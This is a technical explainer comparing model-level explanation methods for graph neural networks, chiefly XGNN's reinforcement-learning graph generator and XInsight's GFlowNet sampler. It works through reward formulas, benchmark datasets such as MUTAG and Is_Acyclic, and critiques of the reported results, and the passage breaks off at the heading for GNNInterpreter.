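# Model-level explanation of graph neural networks: reinforcement-learning, embedding-based and diffusion-based methods compared

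## What it means to explain a graph classifier as a whole

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes on a graph, a set of nodes with edges between them, by passing information between connected nodes. Molecules are the standard example, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Many GNNs are classifiers that assign a whole graph to one of a few classes, such as molecules that cause mutations in bacteria and molecules that do not. Like other deep networks, they compute their answers using thousands of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so researchers have built separate methods to find out what a trained classifier responds to.

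A model-level explanation is a graph, or a set of graphs, that shows what makes the classifier predict a given class, independent of any one input. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for generating one, which builds the graph edge by edge with reinforcement learning. Of the later methods, GNNInterpreter optimises the probability of each edge, and D4Explainer uses diffusion to denoise a random graph step by step. All three methods explain a trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed during the search.

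### From a molecule to a class score

A classifier receives a graph as two tables. The node feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and describes what each node is. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the pair and a 0 where none does. Take nitromethane without its hydrogens: a carbon atom bonded to a nitrogen atom, which carries two oxygens. With seven possible atom types (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, iodine, chlorine and bromine), $X$ has four rows and seven columns, and a single 1 in each row marks the type. In the order C, N, O, O, the adjacency matrix is

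$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&1\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

These tables do not record whether a bond is single or double. Some classifiers also take a matrix of edge features to capture this, but XGNN's classifiers ignore bond types for simplicity.

The network then runs several rounds of message passing. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), break a round into three operations: compute a message from each neighbour, aggregate the messages, and update the node's own vector. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common variant, one layer does all of this at once:

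$$X_{i+1}=f\left(D^{-1/2}\hat{A}D^{-1/2}X_iW_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{A}=A+I$ counts each node among its own neighbours, $D$ contains the resulting neighbour counts, which are used to scale the sums, $W_i$ contains the learned weights, and $f$ is a non-linear function. For the nitrogen, whose count is 4, the layer adds a quarter of its own vector to about 0.35 of the vector of each of its three neighbours, then applies the weights. The carbon gets half of its own vector plus about 0.35 of the nitrogen's. The oxygens therefore affect the carbon's vector only from the second layer on, when the nitrogen's vector already includes information from them.

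After the last layer, every atom has a vector, and the classifier must combine these vectors into one. This step is called pooling, and its result is the graph embedding. Because the numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, pooling must give the same result whatever order the atoms are in. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin et al., 2024) lists the mean, the maximum and the sum as the usual choices. In one of XGNN's test classifiers, three GCN layers give each atom 32, then 48, then 64 numbers, and averaging yields an embedding of 64 numbers for a molecule of any size. Two fully connected layers turn the embedding into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

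### One prediction or a whole class

Most work on explaining GNNs concerns single predictions. An instance-level method (also called "local" or "example-level") starts from one input graph, such as a molecule, and marks the atoms or bonds that mattered for its classification. GNNExplainer, the best known, learns a mask over the graph's edges and features that preserves the prediction. When explaining a class as a whole, there is no single input to mark, so a model-level method has to generate a graph.

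Yuan, Yu and colleagues point out in their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) that an instance-level explanation is easier to understand because it is part of a real input, but that an expert must read many of them before trusting the classifier. Model-level explanations require less reading, but their patterns "may not even exist in the real-world", and the XGNN paper acknowledges that such explanations are less precise.

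Wang and Shen, in *GNNInterpreter* (2022), give a reason for model-level explanation besides saving labour. Some classifiers learn the evidence for one class and assign the other by default. An instance-level method will still highlight part of a molecule from the default class, even though no part of it caused the prediction. Wang and Shen gave 1,000 random graphs to a classifier that labels molecules as mutagens or non-mutagens, and the average probability of "non-mutagen" was 0.932. This is consistent with a default class but doesn't prove there is one, because random graphs look nothing like the molecules the classifier was trained on and its output on them could be an accident. Still, a search over a whole class can reveal that the classifier will assign nearly any graph to it, which is hard to discover by studying one molecule at a time.

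Explaining a classifier also differs from describing its dataset, as Yue, Qu and Gan note in *GIN-Graph* (2025). Counting the most common substructures in mutagenic molecules tells us about chemistry, but determining whether the classifier relies on those substructures requires examining its output. The two kinds of explanation may look alike when the classifier has learned the data perfectly.

### The shared objective

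Yuan and Tang's group wrote the task as an optimisation problem. For a trained classifier $f$ and a target class $c$, find

$$G^{*}=\arg\max_{G}P(f(G)=c)$$

that is, the graph to which the classifier gives the highest probability of belonging to class $c$. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *D4Explainer* (2023), and Yue's group state the same objective in almost the same symbols. DiGNNExplainer, the system in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025), comes at it from the other end: it generates a collection of graphs and returns the one with the highest probability for the class. The formula puts no limit on the size of $G$. Where repeating a pattern raises the score, the best graph can keep growing, which is why the methods cap or penalise the number of nodes or edges.

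The idea comes from work on image networks, where it is called input optimisation. Yue and colleagues trace it to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal. Input optimisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input, the reverse of what happens in training. It starts from an image of random pixels, computes how the score of the target class would change with each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The result is an abstract picture of what the network associates with the class.

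The procedure fails on graphs because it needs to change the input by small amounts. A pixel can become 3% brighter, but an entry of the adjacency matrix is either 0 or 1, so a bond is either present or absent. Trying every graph is also infeasible. Eighteen numbered atoms form 153 pairs, so there are $2^{153}$, or about $10^{46}$, ways to place the bonds, even before choosing atom types.

One could let the entries take fractional values and optimise those, but the result would be hard to interpret. A person may still make out an ear or a wheel in a blurred image, but can't make similar sense of a graph in which every atom has 0.4 of a bond to every other atom and is itself 30% carbon and 70% nitrogen. Any method that uses fractional values must therefore convert its result to a definite graph at the end, and the classifier may score that graph differently from the fractional one.

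Domain rules cause a separate difficulty. For example, an atom cannot form more bonds than its valency allows, which is four for carbon. A graph either obeys this rule or breaks it, so the rule provides no gradient and cannot simply serve as another term in the objective. XGNN instead uses hand-written validity rules that lower the reward during generation.

### Why the highest score can mean nothing

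Even if a method overcame all of these difficulties and found the true maximum, the result could still be useless. Training shapes a classifier's behaviour on graphs like those in the training set, called in-distribution graphs. It doesn't correct the classifier's output on other graphs, so some of them may get very high scores by accident. A search guided only by the score isn't constrained to stay near real molecules.

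Wang and Shen demonstrated the effect by removing part of their own method, GNNInterpreter. It normally maximises the class score together with embedding similarity, the closeness of the explanation graph's embedding to the average embedding of the class. When they dropped the similarity term and searched again for a mutagenic graph, the class score rose well above its earlier level, so the new graph was the better explanation by the shared objective. But it no longer contained the nitro group (NO₂), the feature that chemists associate with mutagenicity in these molecules.

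Adding similarity does not always solve the problem. Yue's group show two graphs for the non-mutagenic class, each with a probability of nearly 100% and an embedding similarity above 0.9. One has edges between almost all of its nodes, and the other is close to a plain chain. A valency rule would reject the first, but the chain need not break any bonding rule, even though it gives the reader no information about the class. Wang and Shen's classifier readily classified random graphs as non-mutagenic, so a high probability for that class is weak evidence of anything.

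Explanations of single predictions have the same fault. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a classifier labels nodes as part of a tree or a cycle, and a method explains a "tree" label by deleting edges until the label flips. The remaining graph contains no cycle, yet the classifier can still assign "cycle" a high probability because the graph is unlike any it has learned to handle.

A strange graph with a high score is a true finding about the classifier, and it is useful to anyone who wants to know how the classifier might fail on odd inputs. Wang and Shen hold that most users want to know how the classifier classifies the graphs it will actually receive, and the strange graph is of little use for that. Pulling the generated graphs towards the training data makes them more realistic, but the harder a method pulls, the more its output may come from the data and describe molecules in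 general rather than the classifier.

### Fidelity, validity and cost

Three standards follow from these difficulties. Fidelity is how far an explanation reflects what the classifier responds to. Nobody can observe that directly, so most papers report the target-class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives the target class when shown the explanation graph. This measure is weak because the methods set out to maximise it. A low value shows that the search failed, but the nonsense graphs just described can also score high. The field has not settled on a replacement. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) observes that evaluations of class-level prototypes still measure how the prototypes contribute to predictions on individual inputs.

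An explanation graph is valid if it could exist in its domain. For molecules, the minimum test is valency, but a graph that passes may still not be a real compound, as Yuan and colleagues say of XGNN's output. Validity also differs from being in-distribution. A possible molecule may resemble nothing in the training set, and a graph may match the training set's average number of bonds per atom even though one of its carbons has five bonds.

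Using a method takes computing time, including the time to train any generator it needs, and human work to write rules and tune settings. Papers usually report the computing time in seconds and mention the human work only briefly, if at all.

In work on single predictions, "fidelity" is a technical term with a narrower meaning. The survey by Yuan and colleagues defines two scores. For $N$ input graphs $G_i$ with predicted classes $y_i$, let $m_i$ mark the parts that an explanation calls important, and let $G_i^{1-m_i}$ be the graph without those parts. Then

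$$\text{Fidelity}+=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\right)$$

Fidelity− has the same form but keeps only the important parts. Suppose a classifier gives a molecule a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic. If deleting its nitro group lowers the probability to 0.30, the molecule adds 0.65 to the sum for Fidelity+, where high values are good. If the nitro group alone scores 0.90, the molecule adds 0.05 to the sum for Fidelity−, where low values are good. The "Fidelity" column in the D4Explainer paper reports a related score, the fall in the original class's probability after the method has altered a given graph. None of these scores applies to a model-level explanation, because it has no original graph to alter.

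### The datasets

Among the handful of datasets that recur in the experiments, MUTAG and Mutagenicity have similar names but are different datasets. Both label molecules by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. MUTAG, from a 1991 study by Asim Kumar Debnath and colleagues, contains only 188 molecules (*No Metric to Rule Them All*, 2025), with about 18 atoms each. Mutagenicity, from work by Jeroen Kazius and colleagues in 2005, has 4,337 molecules with about 30 atoms each. *Molecular Representation Learning via Heterogeneous Motif Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists the two side by side.

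The confusion arises because some papers shorten the larger set's name to "Mutag". The D4Explainer paper does this, as does a table in *MAGE* (2024), which builds explanations from motifs, small recurring subgraphs such as rings. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) also wrongly credits the larger set's 4,337 molecules to the 1991 study. XGNN and GNNInterpreter used the small set. The classifiers differ too: Wang and Shen explained a GCN with 94.7% test accuracy on MUTAG, while Chen's group explained a different type of network with 87% on Mutagenicity. Probabilities in one paper's "MUTAG" column are therefore hardly comparable with those in another's "Mutag" column.

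Researchers also disagree about what a good explanation of MUTAG should contain. Yuan and Tang's group look for carbon rings and nitro groups (NO₂) in the mutagenic class. Wang and Shen regard carbon rings as common to both classes and expect mutagens to have more nitro groups. Yue's group look for NH₂ as well as NO₂. MUTAG is a collection of nitro compounds, so the presence of one nitro group can hardly separate the classes. Wang and Shen's emphasis on the number of nitro groups therefore seems the most plausible of the three views.

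The other datasets are synthetic, so their makers know exactly what decides the class.

| Dataset | Average nodes | Average edges | Classes | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 17.93 | 19.79 | 2 | Mutagenic effect |
| Mutagenicity ("Mutag") | 30.32 | 30.77 | 2 | Mutagenic effect |
| Is_Acyclic | 28.46 | 30.04 | 2 | Whether the graph contains a cycle |
| Cyclicity | 52.51 | 52.76 | 3 | Edge colours within a cycle |
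| Motif | 57.07 | 77.36 | 5 | Which motif, if any, is present |
| Shape | 30.17 | 71.86 | 5 | Overall shape |
| BA-3Motif | 21.92 | 29.51 | 3 | Which motif is present |

The XGNN team made Is_Acyclic from families of simple graphs. The cyclic ones are grids, wheels, rings and circular ladders, and the acyclic ones are stars, paths and trees. Wang and Shen made Cyclicity, Motif and Shape. In Cyclicity, every edge is red or green. A graph with an all-red cycle is "red cyclic", one with an all-green cycle is "green cyclic", and a graph whose only cycle mixes the colours counts as acyclic. Motif has five classes of random graphs with nodes in five colours. Graphs in four of the classes have a small pattern attached: a house (a square with a triangular roof), a house with both diagonals drawn in, four nodes all connected to each other, or five nodes connected the same way. Graphs in the fifth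 class have none of these patterns. The classes in Shape are lollipops, wheels, grids, stars and everything else. BA-3Motif, which Chen's group used, has 3,000 graphs, each with a house, a cycle or a grid attached to a base graph from the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links.

Explanations are easier to check when the labelling rule is known, but that rule only approximates the right answer, because the classifier may have learned a different rule that gives mostly the same labels. For example, Yuan and Tang's group trained a classifier on Is_Acyclic that labelled 97.8% of its training graphs correctly, so the rule it learned was not exactly whether a graph contains a cycle.

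## XGNN: building the graph edge by edge with reinforcement learning

XGNN starts from a single node and adds one whole edge at a time, so every intermediate result is a graph that the classifier can score. It trains a second neural network, the generator, to decide where the next edge goes. Because this choice has no gradient, Yuan and colleagues train the generator by reinforcement learning. After the generator takes an action, the method computes a numerical reward and updates the generator's weights to make that action more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative.

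### Choosing an edge

The state at step $t$ is the partly built graph $G_t$. For molecules, the first state is usually a single carbon atom, since organic compounds generally contain carbon, but the user can start from another atom or from a small graph chosen using domain knowledge.

Each action adds one edge, defined by a start node and an end node. The start node must already be in the graph. The end node can be any other node in the graph or a new node from the candidate set $C$, which holds one node of each type in the dataset. The set contains seven atoms for MUTAG and one unlabeled node for Is_Acyclic. Every new node is joined to an existing one, so the graph stays connected, and a new edge between two existing nodes always creates a cycle.

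When the graph has four atoms, a new edge can start at any of the four and end at one of the other three or one of seven candidates, which gives 40 possible actions. This is manageable compared with the $10^{46}$ ways of placing bonds among 18 atoms. The drawback is that early choices constrain later ones, because no action removes an edge. Generation stops after a preset number of steps or nodes.

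The generator is itself a small GNN. It takes in the current graph together with the candidate nodes, which have no edges yet. A fully connected layer and three GCN layers turn each node into a vector of 32 numbers. A small network then converts these vectors into one probability per node, $p_{\text{start}}$, for the choice of start node. A second small network receives all the vectors again, each with the vector of the chosen start node appended, and produces $p_{\text{end}}$. The method samples both nodes after multiplying the probabilities by a mask of ones and zeros:

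$$a_{\text{start}}\sim p_{\text{start}}\cdot m_{\text{start}},\qquad a_{\text{end}}\sim p_{\text{end}}\cdot m_{\text{end}}$$

The first mask has zeros for all the candidates, because an edge can't start from a node that isn't in the graph. The second has a single zero, for the start node, because a node can't bond to itself. The masks could also have excluded atoms with no free bonds, since this is known before the edge is added, but XGNN allows these edges and penalizes them through the reward.

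The loss for a step is

$$\mathcal{L}_g=-R_t\left(\mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_{\text{start}},a_{\text{start}})+\mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_{\text{end}},a_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward and $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy. There seems to be a slip in this formula. Cross-entropy normally means $-\log p(a)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator gave to the node it picked. With that meaning, the minus sign at the front would make rewarded actions rarer. The training works as the paper describes it if the loss is $R_t$ times the cross-entropy, and the example below uses that version.

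### The reward

The reward has three parts:

$$R_t=\left[p(f(G_{t+1})=c)-\frac{1}{\ell}\right]+\lambda_1\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[p(f(\text{Rollout}_i(G_{t+1}))=c)-\frac{1}{\ell}\right]+\lambda_2R_{t,r}$$

The first bracket is the predicted probability that the new graph belongs to the target class, minus $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of classes. Subtracting $1/\ell$ makes the bracket zero when this probability equals that of a random guess, which is 0.5 for two classes.

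The sum is included because a partial graph can score badly and still lead to a good one. The generator completes the new graph $m$ times, and the classifier scores each finished graph in the same way. Yuan and colleagues use ten of these rollouts per step and set $\lambda_1$ to 1.

The last part, $R_{t,r}$, is for the hand-written rules. Two of them apply to every dataset: no pair of nodes may have more than one edge between them, and the graph may not exceed the maximum number of nodes. For molecules there is a third, that no atom may have more neighbours than its valency allows. On Is_Acyclic a violation gives $R_{t,r}=-1$, with $\lambda_2=1$. On MUTAG a violation sets the whole reward to −1, whatever the classifier's output. (The paper also gives $\lambda_2=2$ for MUTAG, which then appears to have nothing to act on.)

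XGNN updates the generator after each step. If $R_t$ was negative, it also undoes the step by removing the new edge, so that $G_{t+1}=G_t$, but it keeps the update.

XGNN undoes any step that earns a negative reward, so its rules prohibit violations rather than just discourage them, at least with two classes. On Is_Acyclic, the first two parts of the reward can each reach at most 0.5, so together they can't quite cancel the penalty of 1 for breaking a rule, and every violation is undone. With three classes, the two parts could add up to 1.33, so under the same settings a graph that broke a rule could survive if the classifier scored it highly enough.

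### A worked step

Suppose the target class is "mutagenic" and the current graph is a four-atom chain of fluorine, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The probabilities here are invented. For the start node, the generator gives the nitrogen a probability of 0.35 and the seven candidates a combined 0.30. The mask removes the candidates, leaving a total of 0.70, so the method picks the nitrogen with probability 0.35/0.70, or 0.50. For the end node, the generator gives 0.36 to a new oxygen and 0.10 to the nitrogen itself. The second mask removes the nitrogen, which raises the new oxygen's probability to 0.36/0.90, or 0.40.

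If sampling yields this pair, the graph gains a second oxygen and contains a nitro group. The classifier gives the new graph a probability of 0.70 for "mutagenic", and the ten rollouts average 0.80. The reward is (0.70 − 0.50) + (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.50, which is positive, so XGNN keeps the step. The two cross-entropies are −ln 0.35 = 1.05 and −ln 0.36 = 1.02, so the loss is 0.50 × 2.07 ≈ 1.04. Reducing this loss raises the probability of both choices for similar graphs.

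The table continues from the new five-atom graph with three different attempts at the next step.

| Attempted edge | Probability of new graph | Rollout average | Rule broken | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorine to a new carbon | 0.90 | 0.90 | Valency | −1 | Undone |
| Carbon to a new chlorine | 0.35 | 0.40 | None | −0.25 | Undone |
| Oxygen to a new carbon | 0.40 | 0.75 | None | +0.15 | Kept |

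The first attempt fails because fluorine can form only one bond and already has it, even though the classifier would have scored the resulting graph at 0.90. The second attempt breaks no rule but moves the graph away from the target class. The third produces a graph that scores below chance on its own and is kept only because of its rollouts.

### Results on Is_Acyclic

On Is_Acyclic, Yuan and colleagues explained a classifier that takes each node's number of neighbours as input, applies two GCN layers, and averages the node vectors. They ran XGNN for both classes with several limits on the number of nodes. Every explanation for "cyclic" contained a cycle, and none for "acyclic" did. The target-class probabilities were high except for the three-node explanation for "cyclic", which can only be a triangle and reached 0.7544. They report that no three-node graph scores higher, which is easy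 to check because there are only four such graphs. They conclude that the classifier very likely works by detecting circular structures and that the explanations make it more trustworthy as a detector of cycles.

The figure of 0.7544 is a reason to doubt that conclusion. Every node in a ring has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours, so two GCN layers give every node the same vector. Averaging these vectors gives the same embedding whether the ring has three nodes or fifty. This classifier, as the paper describes it, must therefore assign every plain ring a probability of 0.7544. If the larger explanations score higher, the cause must be something other than the presence of a cycle, perhaps nodes with three or more neighbours.

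A classifier could also separate the two classes just as well by looking only for dead ends, meaning nodes with a single neighbour, instead of cycles. All the stars, paths and trees in Is_Acyclic have dead ends, while the rings, wheels, ladders and ordinary grids have none. Testing the classifier on rings with several dead ends attached would help to tell these rules apart, but the paper has no such test.

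### Results on MUTAG

In their first experiments on MUTAG, Yuan and colleagues started every graph from a carbon atom. The explanations for "mutagenic" often contained carbon rings and nitro groups, which the team took as a sign that the classifier had learned real chemistry. Chlorine was common in the explanations for "non-mutagenic", and the classifier always gave that label to graphs combining chlorine, bromine and fluorine.

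The next experiment fixed the limit at five nodes, kept "mutagenic" as the target, and started from each of the seven atom types in turn. For every starting atom, XGNN found a graph that the classifier labelled mutagenic with high probability. Carbon rings and nitro groups appeared again in some of the graphs that began with carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, iodine or fluorine. But XGNN also generated graphs containing chlorine that the classifier still labelled mutagenic, which contradicted the earlier pattern.

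The paper argues that if all molecules with chlorine should be non-mutagenic, these graphs expose a limitation of the classifier, which its developers could correct by giving chlorine compounds more emphasis in training. That premise is doubtful, because some chlorine compounds, such as vinyl chloride, are mutagens. The first set of explanations showed only that chlorine occurs in graphs the classifier labels non-mutagenic, not that chlorine determines the label. A classifier that adds up evidence could count chlorine against mutagenicity but give more weight to a nitro group. The chlorine graphs are therefore better read as a correction to the first interpretation of the explanations than as proof of a fault in the classifier.

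The results also depend heavily on the starting point. Searches that began only with carbon suggested a simple rule about chlorine, but the rule no longer held when the starting atom was changed.

The lack of a baseline limits what these experiments can establish. The paper omits one on the grounds that no other model-level method existed and that instance-level methods answer a different question. That is a fair reason for not comparing against published methods, but the team could have made simpler comparisons. Only 853 connected graphs have seven unlabelled nodes, so for small explanations on Is_Acyclic they could have scored every graph and checked how often the generator found the best one, as they did for three nodes. The paper also shows only a selection of the MUTAG graphs, and does not report how the others looked or how much the results changed between runs.

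The chemical check was also minimal. Without bond types, it couldn't detect when double bonds would push an atom over its valence limit. For example, a carbon with four neighbours passed even if one of them could only be attached by a double bond.

### What hand-written rules cost

Wang and Shen object that XGNN's rules are tedious to write and require an expert, who may not be available, and that for many kinds of data nobody can state the rules as a program. Valency is close to the best case for XGNN because each element has a known limit that takes one line of code. It would be much harder to write rules for what makes a graph of online conversations realistic.

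Where rules do exist, however, XGNN can enforce them strictly if there are two classes. It undoes any step that breaks a listed rule, so no finished explanation breaks one. A method that only pulls its graphs towards the training data can make violations rarer but can't rule them out. However, XGNN's rules don't protect against problems that its user failed to anticipate.

The candidate set works only if a dataset has a short list of node types. If nodes carried a continuous measurement, such as a temperature, the list would be infinite. XGNN also can't produce edges of different kinds, because an action decides only whether an edge exists. This excludes datasets with coloured edges, such as Cyclicity.

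Wang and Shen also object that XGNN explains one black box by training another. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the explanation is the generated graph, which anyone can feed to the classifier and score without understanding the generator. The generator's opacity matters when the search fails, because it is then hard to tell whether the classifier, the reward or the generator caused the failure.

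### The rerun on Is_Acyclic

That situation arose when Wang and Shen tried to repeat the Is_Acyclic experiment. The original classifier's trained weights were online, but they couldn't load them because the code defining the network was missing, so they trained their own classifier. It had four GCN layers instead of two and used max pooling instead of average pooling. It classified the test graphs perfectly.

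XGNN failed on the Is_Acyclic classifier. Its 1,000 explanation graphs for the target "cyclic" had an average target-class probability of 0.076, lower than the 0.143 for random graphs. The average for "acyclic" was 0.927. XGNN did not produce a graph with more than two nodes for either target, although Wang and Shen report tuning it extensively. They had the same trouble on Motif and Shape, where they judged XGNN's explanations too poor to report. Their own method, GNNInterpreter, reached 0.999 and 1.000 on Is_Acyclic.

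The explanation for "acyclic" is poor despite its high figure. A pair of joined nodes contains no cycle, so the label is right, but readers can't learn from this graph how the classifier treats trees or paths. Someone who checked only the target-class probability would have missed this failure.

Wang and Shen don't explain why the searches stalled. One possible cause is that XGNN undoes steps with negative reward. This explanation is inferred from the published algorithm and figures, and nobody has reported testing it.

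For the cyclic class, the smallest possible cycle is a triangle, so a search that starts from one node must first build a single edge and then a three-node chain. Both are acyclic, so an accurate classifier will give them a low score for this class. If a single edge scores 0.076, the first part of the reward is 0.076 − 0.5 = −0.424. XGNN then keeps the step only if the rollouts average more than 0.924, which is unlikely with an untrained generator. If the rollouts scored about the same as random graphs, at 0.143, the total would be −0.424 − 0.357 = −0.781, and XGNN would undo the step.

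Training doesn't obviously solve this problem, because the generator has no other first move to learn. With one node in the graph and one blank node in the candidate set, the masks allow only one action. The search would repeatedly add and remove the same edge until it ran out of steps. The original experiment could have avoided this if its classifier made less confident predictions for tiny graphs, but the paper doesn't report how that classifier scored a single edge.

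The same explanation doesn't work for the acyclic class. A single edge scores about 0.927 for this class, which contributes +0.427 to the first part of the reward. Random graphs averaged 0.857, so if the rollouts scored the same, they would add 0.357. The total of 0.784 is far above zero, so XGNN would keep the edge, and longer chains and trees should earn positive rewards too. XGNN would undo the edge only if the rollouts averaged less than 0.073. Nearly all of them would have to end in graphs classified as cyclic with high confidence, which is unlikely given the classifier's output on random graphs. Something else must have stopped this search at two nodes, possibly the settings or the way the code handled unlabelled nodes, and it may have affected the cyclic search as well. Running XGNN again with the undoing switched off would show how much of the cyclic failure the undoing caused.

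The new classifier's perfect test score doesn't mean that it had learned to recognise cycles in general. Wang and Shen generated the random graphs by scattering points and joining those close together. Graphs of this type with about 28 nodes almost always contain cycles, yet the classifier leaned heavily towards "acyclic" on them.

The evidence for this failure comes from one team's attempt with one classifier. On MUTAG, XGNN has worked for others. Wang and Shen obtained average probabilities above 0.98 for both classes, and so did Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues, in *[Re] Gnninterpreter*, a replication study that didn't run XGNN on Is_Acyclic. A second implementation of XGNN could help settle the matter. In December 2023, *Implementing XGNN*, by GitHub user SimonBele (2023), proposed one for PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, but the proposal included no results and was still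 open in November 2025. Its description of the rollouts also differs from the original, since each one tries a single further action, while XGNN continues until the graph is finished. Part of the difficulty was that the library's explanation tools were designed for masks over an existing input and didn't accommodate explanations made of new graphs.

### XInsight: sampling in proportion to reward

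XGNN looks for the graph with the highest reward, so it may miss patterns when a class has more than one. *XInsight* (Laird, Madushanka and colleagues, 2023) keeps XGNN's way of building a graph but uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet) as the generator. A GFlowNet is trained so that its chance of producing an object is proportional to the object's reward. If only three graphs were possible, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a perfect maximiser would always return the first, while a perfect GFlowNet would return them in one half, one third and one sixth of its attempts.

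Laird's team calls XInsight the first use of GFlowNets to explain GNNs. This claim is true at most for model-level explanation, because *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* presents a GFlowNet that explains predictions by sampling subgraphs.

As in XGNN, an action in XInsight picks a start node from the graph and an end node from the graph or from a set of building blocks. The generator can also choose to stop. The reward comes once, at the end, and has no term for rules:

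$$R(G)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,p(f(G)=c) & \text{if the classifier assigns } G \text{ to class } c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Unfinished graphs are not scored, so the single edge and the three-node chain that come before a triangle incur no penalty. This avoids the problem described above for the cyclic class.

The training condition, which Malkin and colleagues introduced under the name "trajectory balance", applies to every sequence of steps that leads to a finished graph $G$:

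$$Z\prod_{t}P_F(G_{t+1}\mid G_t)=R(G)\prod_{t}P_B(G_t\mid G_{t+1})$$

$P_F$ is the forward probability, the chance that the generator takes a given step. $P_B$ is the backward probability, the chance that a given graph was reached from a particular previous state. $Z$ is a single learned number that should end up equal to the total reward of all possible graphs.

The backward probabilities correct for the fact that some graphs can be built in more ways than others. If building starts from a carbon, a nitrogen and an oxygen can be attached to it in either order, but the chain carbon–nitrogen–oxygen can be built in only one. Without a correction, graphs with many possible histories could appear too often. The condition prevents this. When it is summed over all the histories of $G$, the backward probabilities add up to one, which leaves $Z\cdot P(G)=R(G)$. The probability of producing $G$ is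 therefore $P(G)=R(G)/Z$, its share of the total reward.

Training reduces the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. In the example with three graphs, $Z$ is 1.8. Suppose the best graph has two equally likely histories, each with backward probability 0.5, and the generator follows one of them with probability 0.1. The left side is 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The loss is $(\ln 0.4)^2$, about 0.84, and it falls to zero when the probability of that history reaches 0.25. When both histories have probability 0.25, the generator produces the graph half the time, which matches its share of the total reward, 0.9 / 1.8.

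Proportional sampling only weakly favours convincing graphs here, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. With two classes, the classifier assigns a graph to the target class only if its probability is above 0.5, so every positive reward lies between $0.5\alpha$ and $\alpha$. A graph with a probability near 1 can therefore appear at most twice as often as one just above 0.5. Raising $\alpha$ doesn't help, because it multiplies every reward and $Z$ by the same factor. Odd graphs with probabilities just above 0.5 may vastly outnumber the convincing ones, so they could dominate the sample. A steeper reward would favour the convincing graphs more strongly. *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025), for example, defines the reward as an exponential, which can turn modest differences in the underlying score into large differences in frequency.

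### What the variety revealed

Laird and colleagues first checked that XInsight could produce graphs of a chosen class. They trained a classifier to 99.58% accuracy on 2,405 cyclic and acyclic graphs, some of which came from another GFlowNet trained with an exact cycle test as its reward. They then showed 16 graphs generated by XInsight, eight with cycles and eight without. They report neither the target-class probabilities of these graphs nor how often XInsight produced a graph of the wrong class, so the experiment shows that the method can work but provides little evidence of how reliably it does.

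The main experiment used a MUTAG classifier with 89% accuracy. XInsight generated 16 compounds, each starting from a carbon atom. The team took the classifier's embedding of each compound, a vector of 32 numbers, and projected the embeddings onto a plane with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar points close together. They saw five groups and looked for a chemical property that might explain the groups.

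They settled on lipophilicity, the tendency to dissolve in fat more readily than in water. It is known to contribute to mutagenicity because it helps a compound pass through cell membranes. They estimated it with a standard formula after adding the hydrogen atoms that MUTAG leaves out. Compounds that the classifier labelled mutagenic generally had higher values than those it labelled non-mutagenic.

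To verify the pattern, the team drew 32 real compounds from MUTAG, 16 from each class. Mean lipophilicity, a measure of how well a compound dissolves in fat, was 4.14 for the mutagenic compounds and 2.18 for the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 such samples. This confirms a pattern in the dataset that the chemists who compiled it had already reported in 1991, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on lipophilicity, which is not among its inputs. Molecules with more carbon rings tend to be more lipophilic, so a classifier that responded to rings would produce the same correlation. Showing that the classifier relies on lipophilicity itself would require pairs of molecules that differ in lipophilicity but are otherwise as similar as possible.

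The five groups contain only 16 compounds, about three each, and the team set UMAP to consider only two neighbours for each point, which tends to break data into small clumps. The sample also included compounds that the classifier labelled non-mutagenic, although the aim was to explain the mutagenic class and the reward for non-mutagenic compounds is zero. Unless the 16 compounds came from two separate training runs, which the paper doesn't mention, the generator was still some way from meeting its training condition.

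The most useful result was an exception to the pattern. Two of the groups had low lipophilicity, but the classifier labelled only one of them non-mutagenic, as expected, and labelled the other mutagenic. Laird and colleagues suggest that either the classifier is wrong about compounds of this kind or it responds to some other property that they share. They leave the question open and say that explaining the group would require quantum-mechanical calculations. A chemist can still use the finding to decide which compounds to examine next, and a search that returned only the highest-scoring graph would probably have missed it. The XGNN team found the chlorine compounds in a similar way, by varying the starting atom and comparing the results.

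Readers must still find the patterns in a sample of explanations themselves, and the sample may contain many near-copies or miss a rare pattern. *GCFX* (2026) adds a selection step to address this. It uses counterfactuals, which are graphs that show what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. A generator proposes many candidates, and a second algorithm picks a small subset that is "representative" and "diverse", so that a few graphs account for as many of the real inputs in the class as possible.

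## GNNInterpreter: optimising edge probabilities towards a class's average embedding

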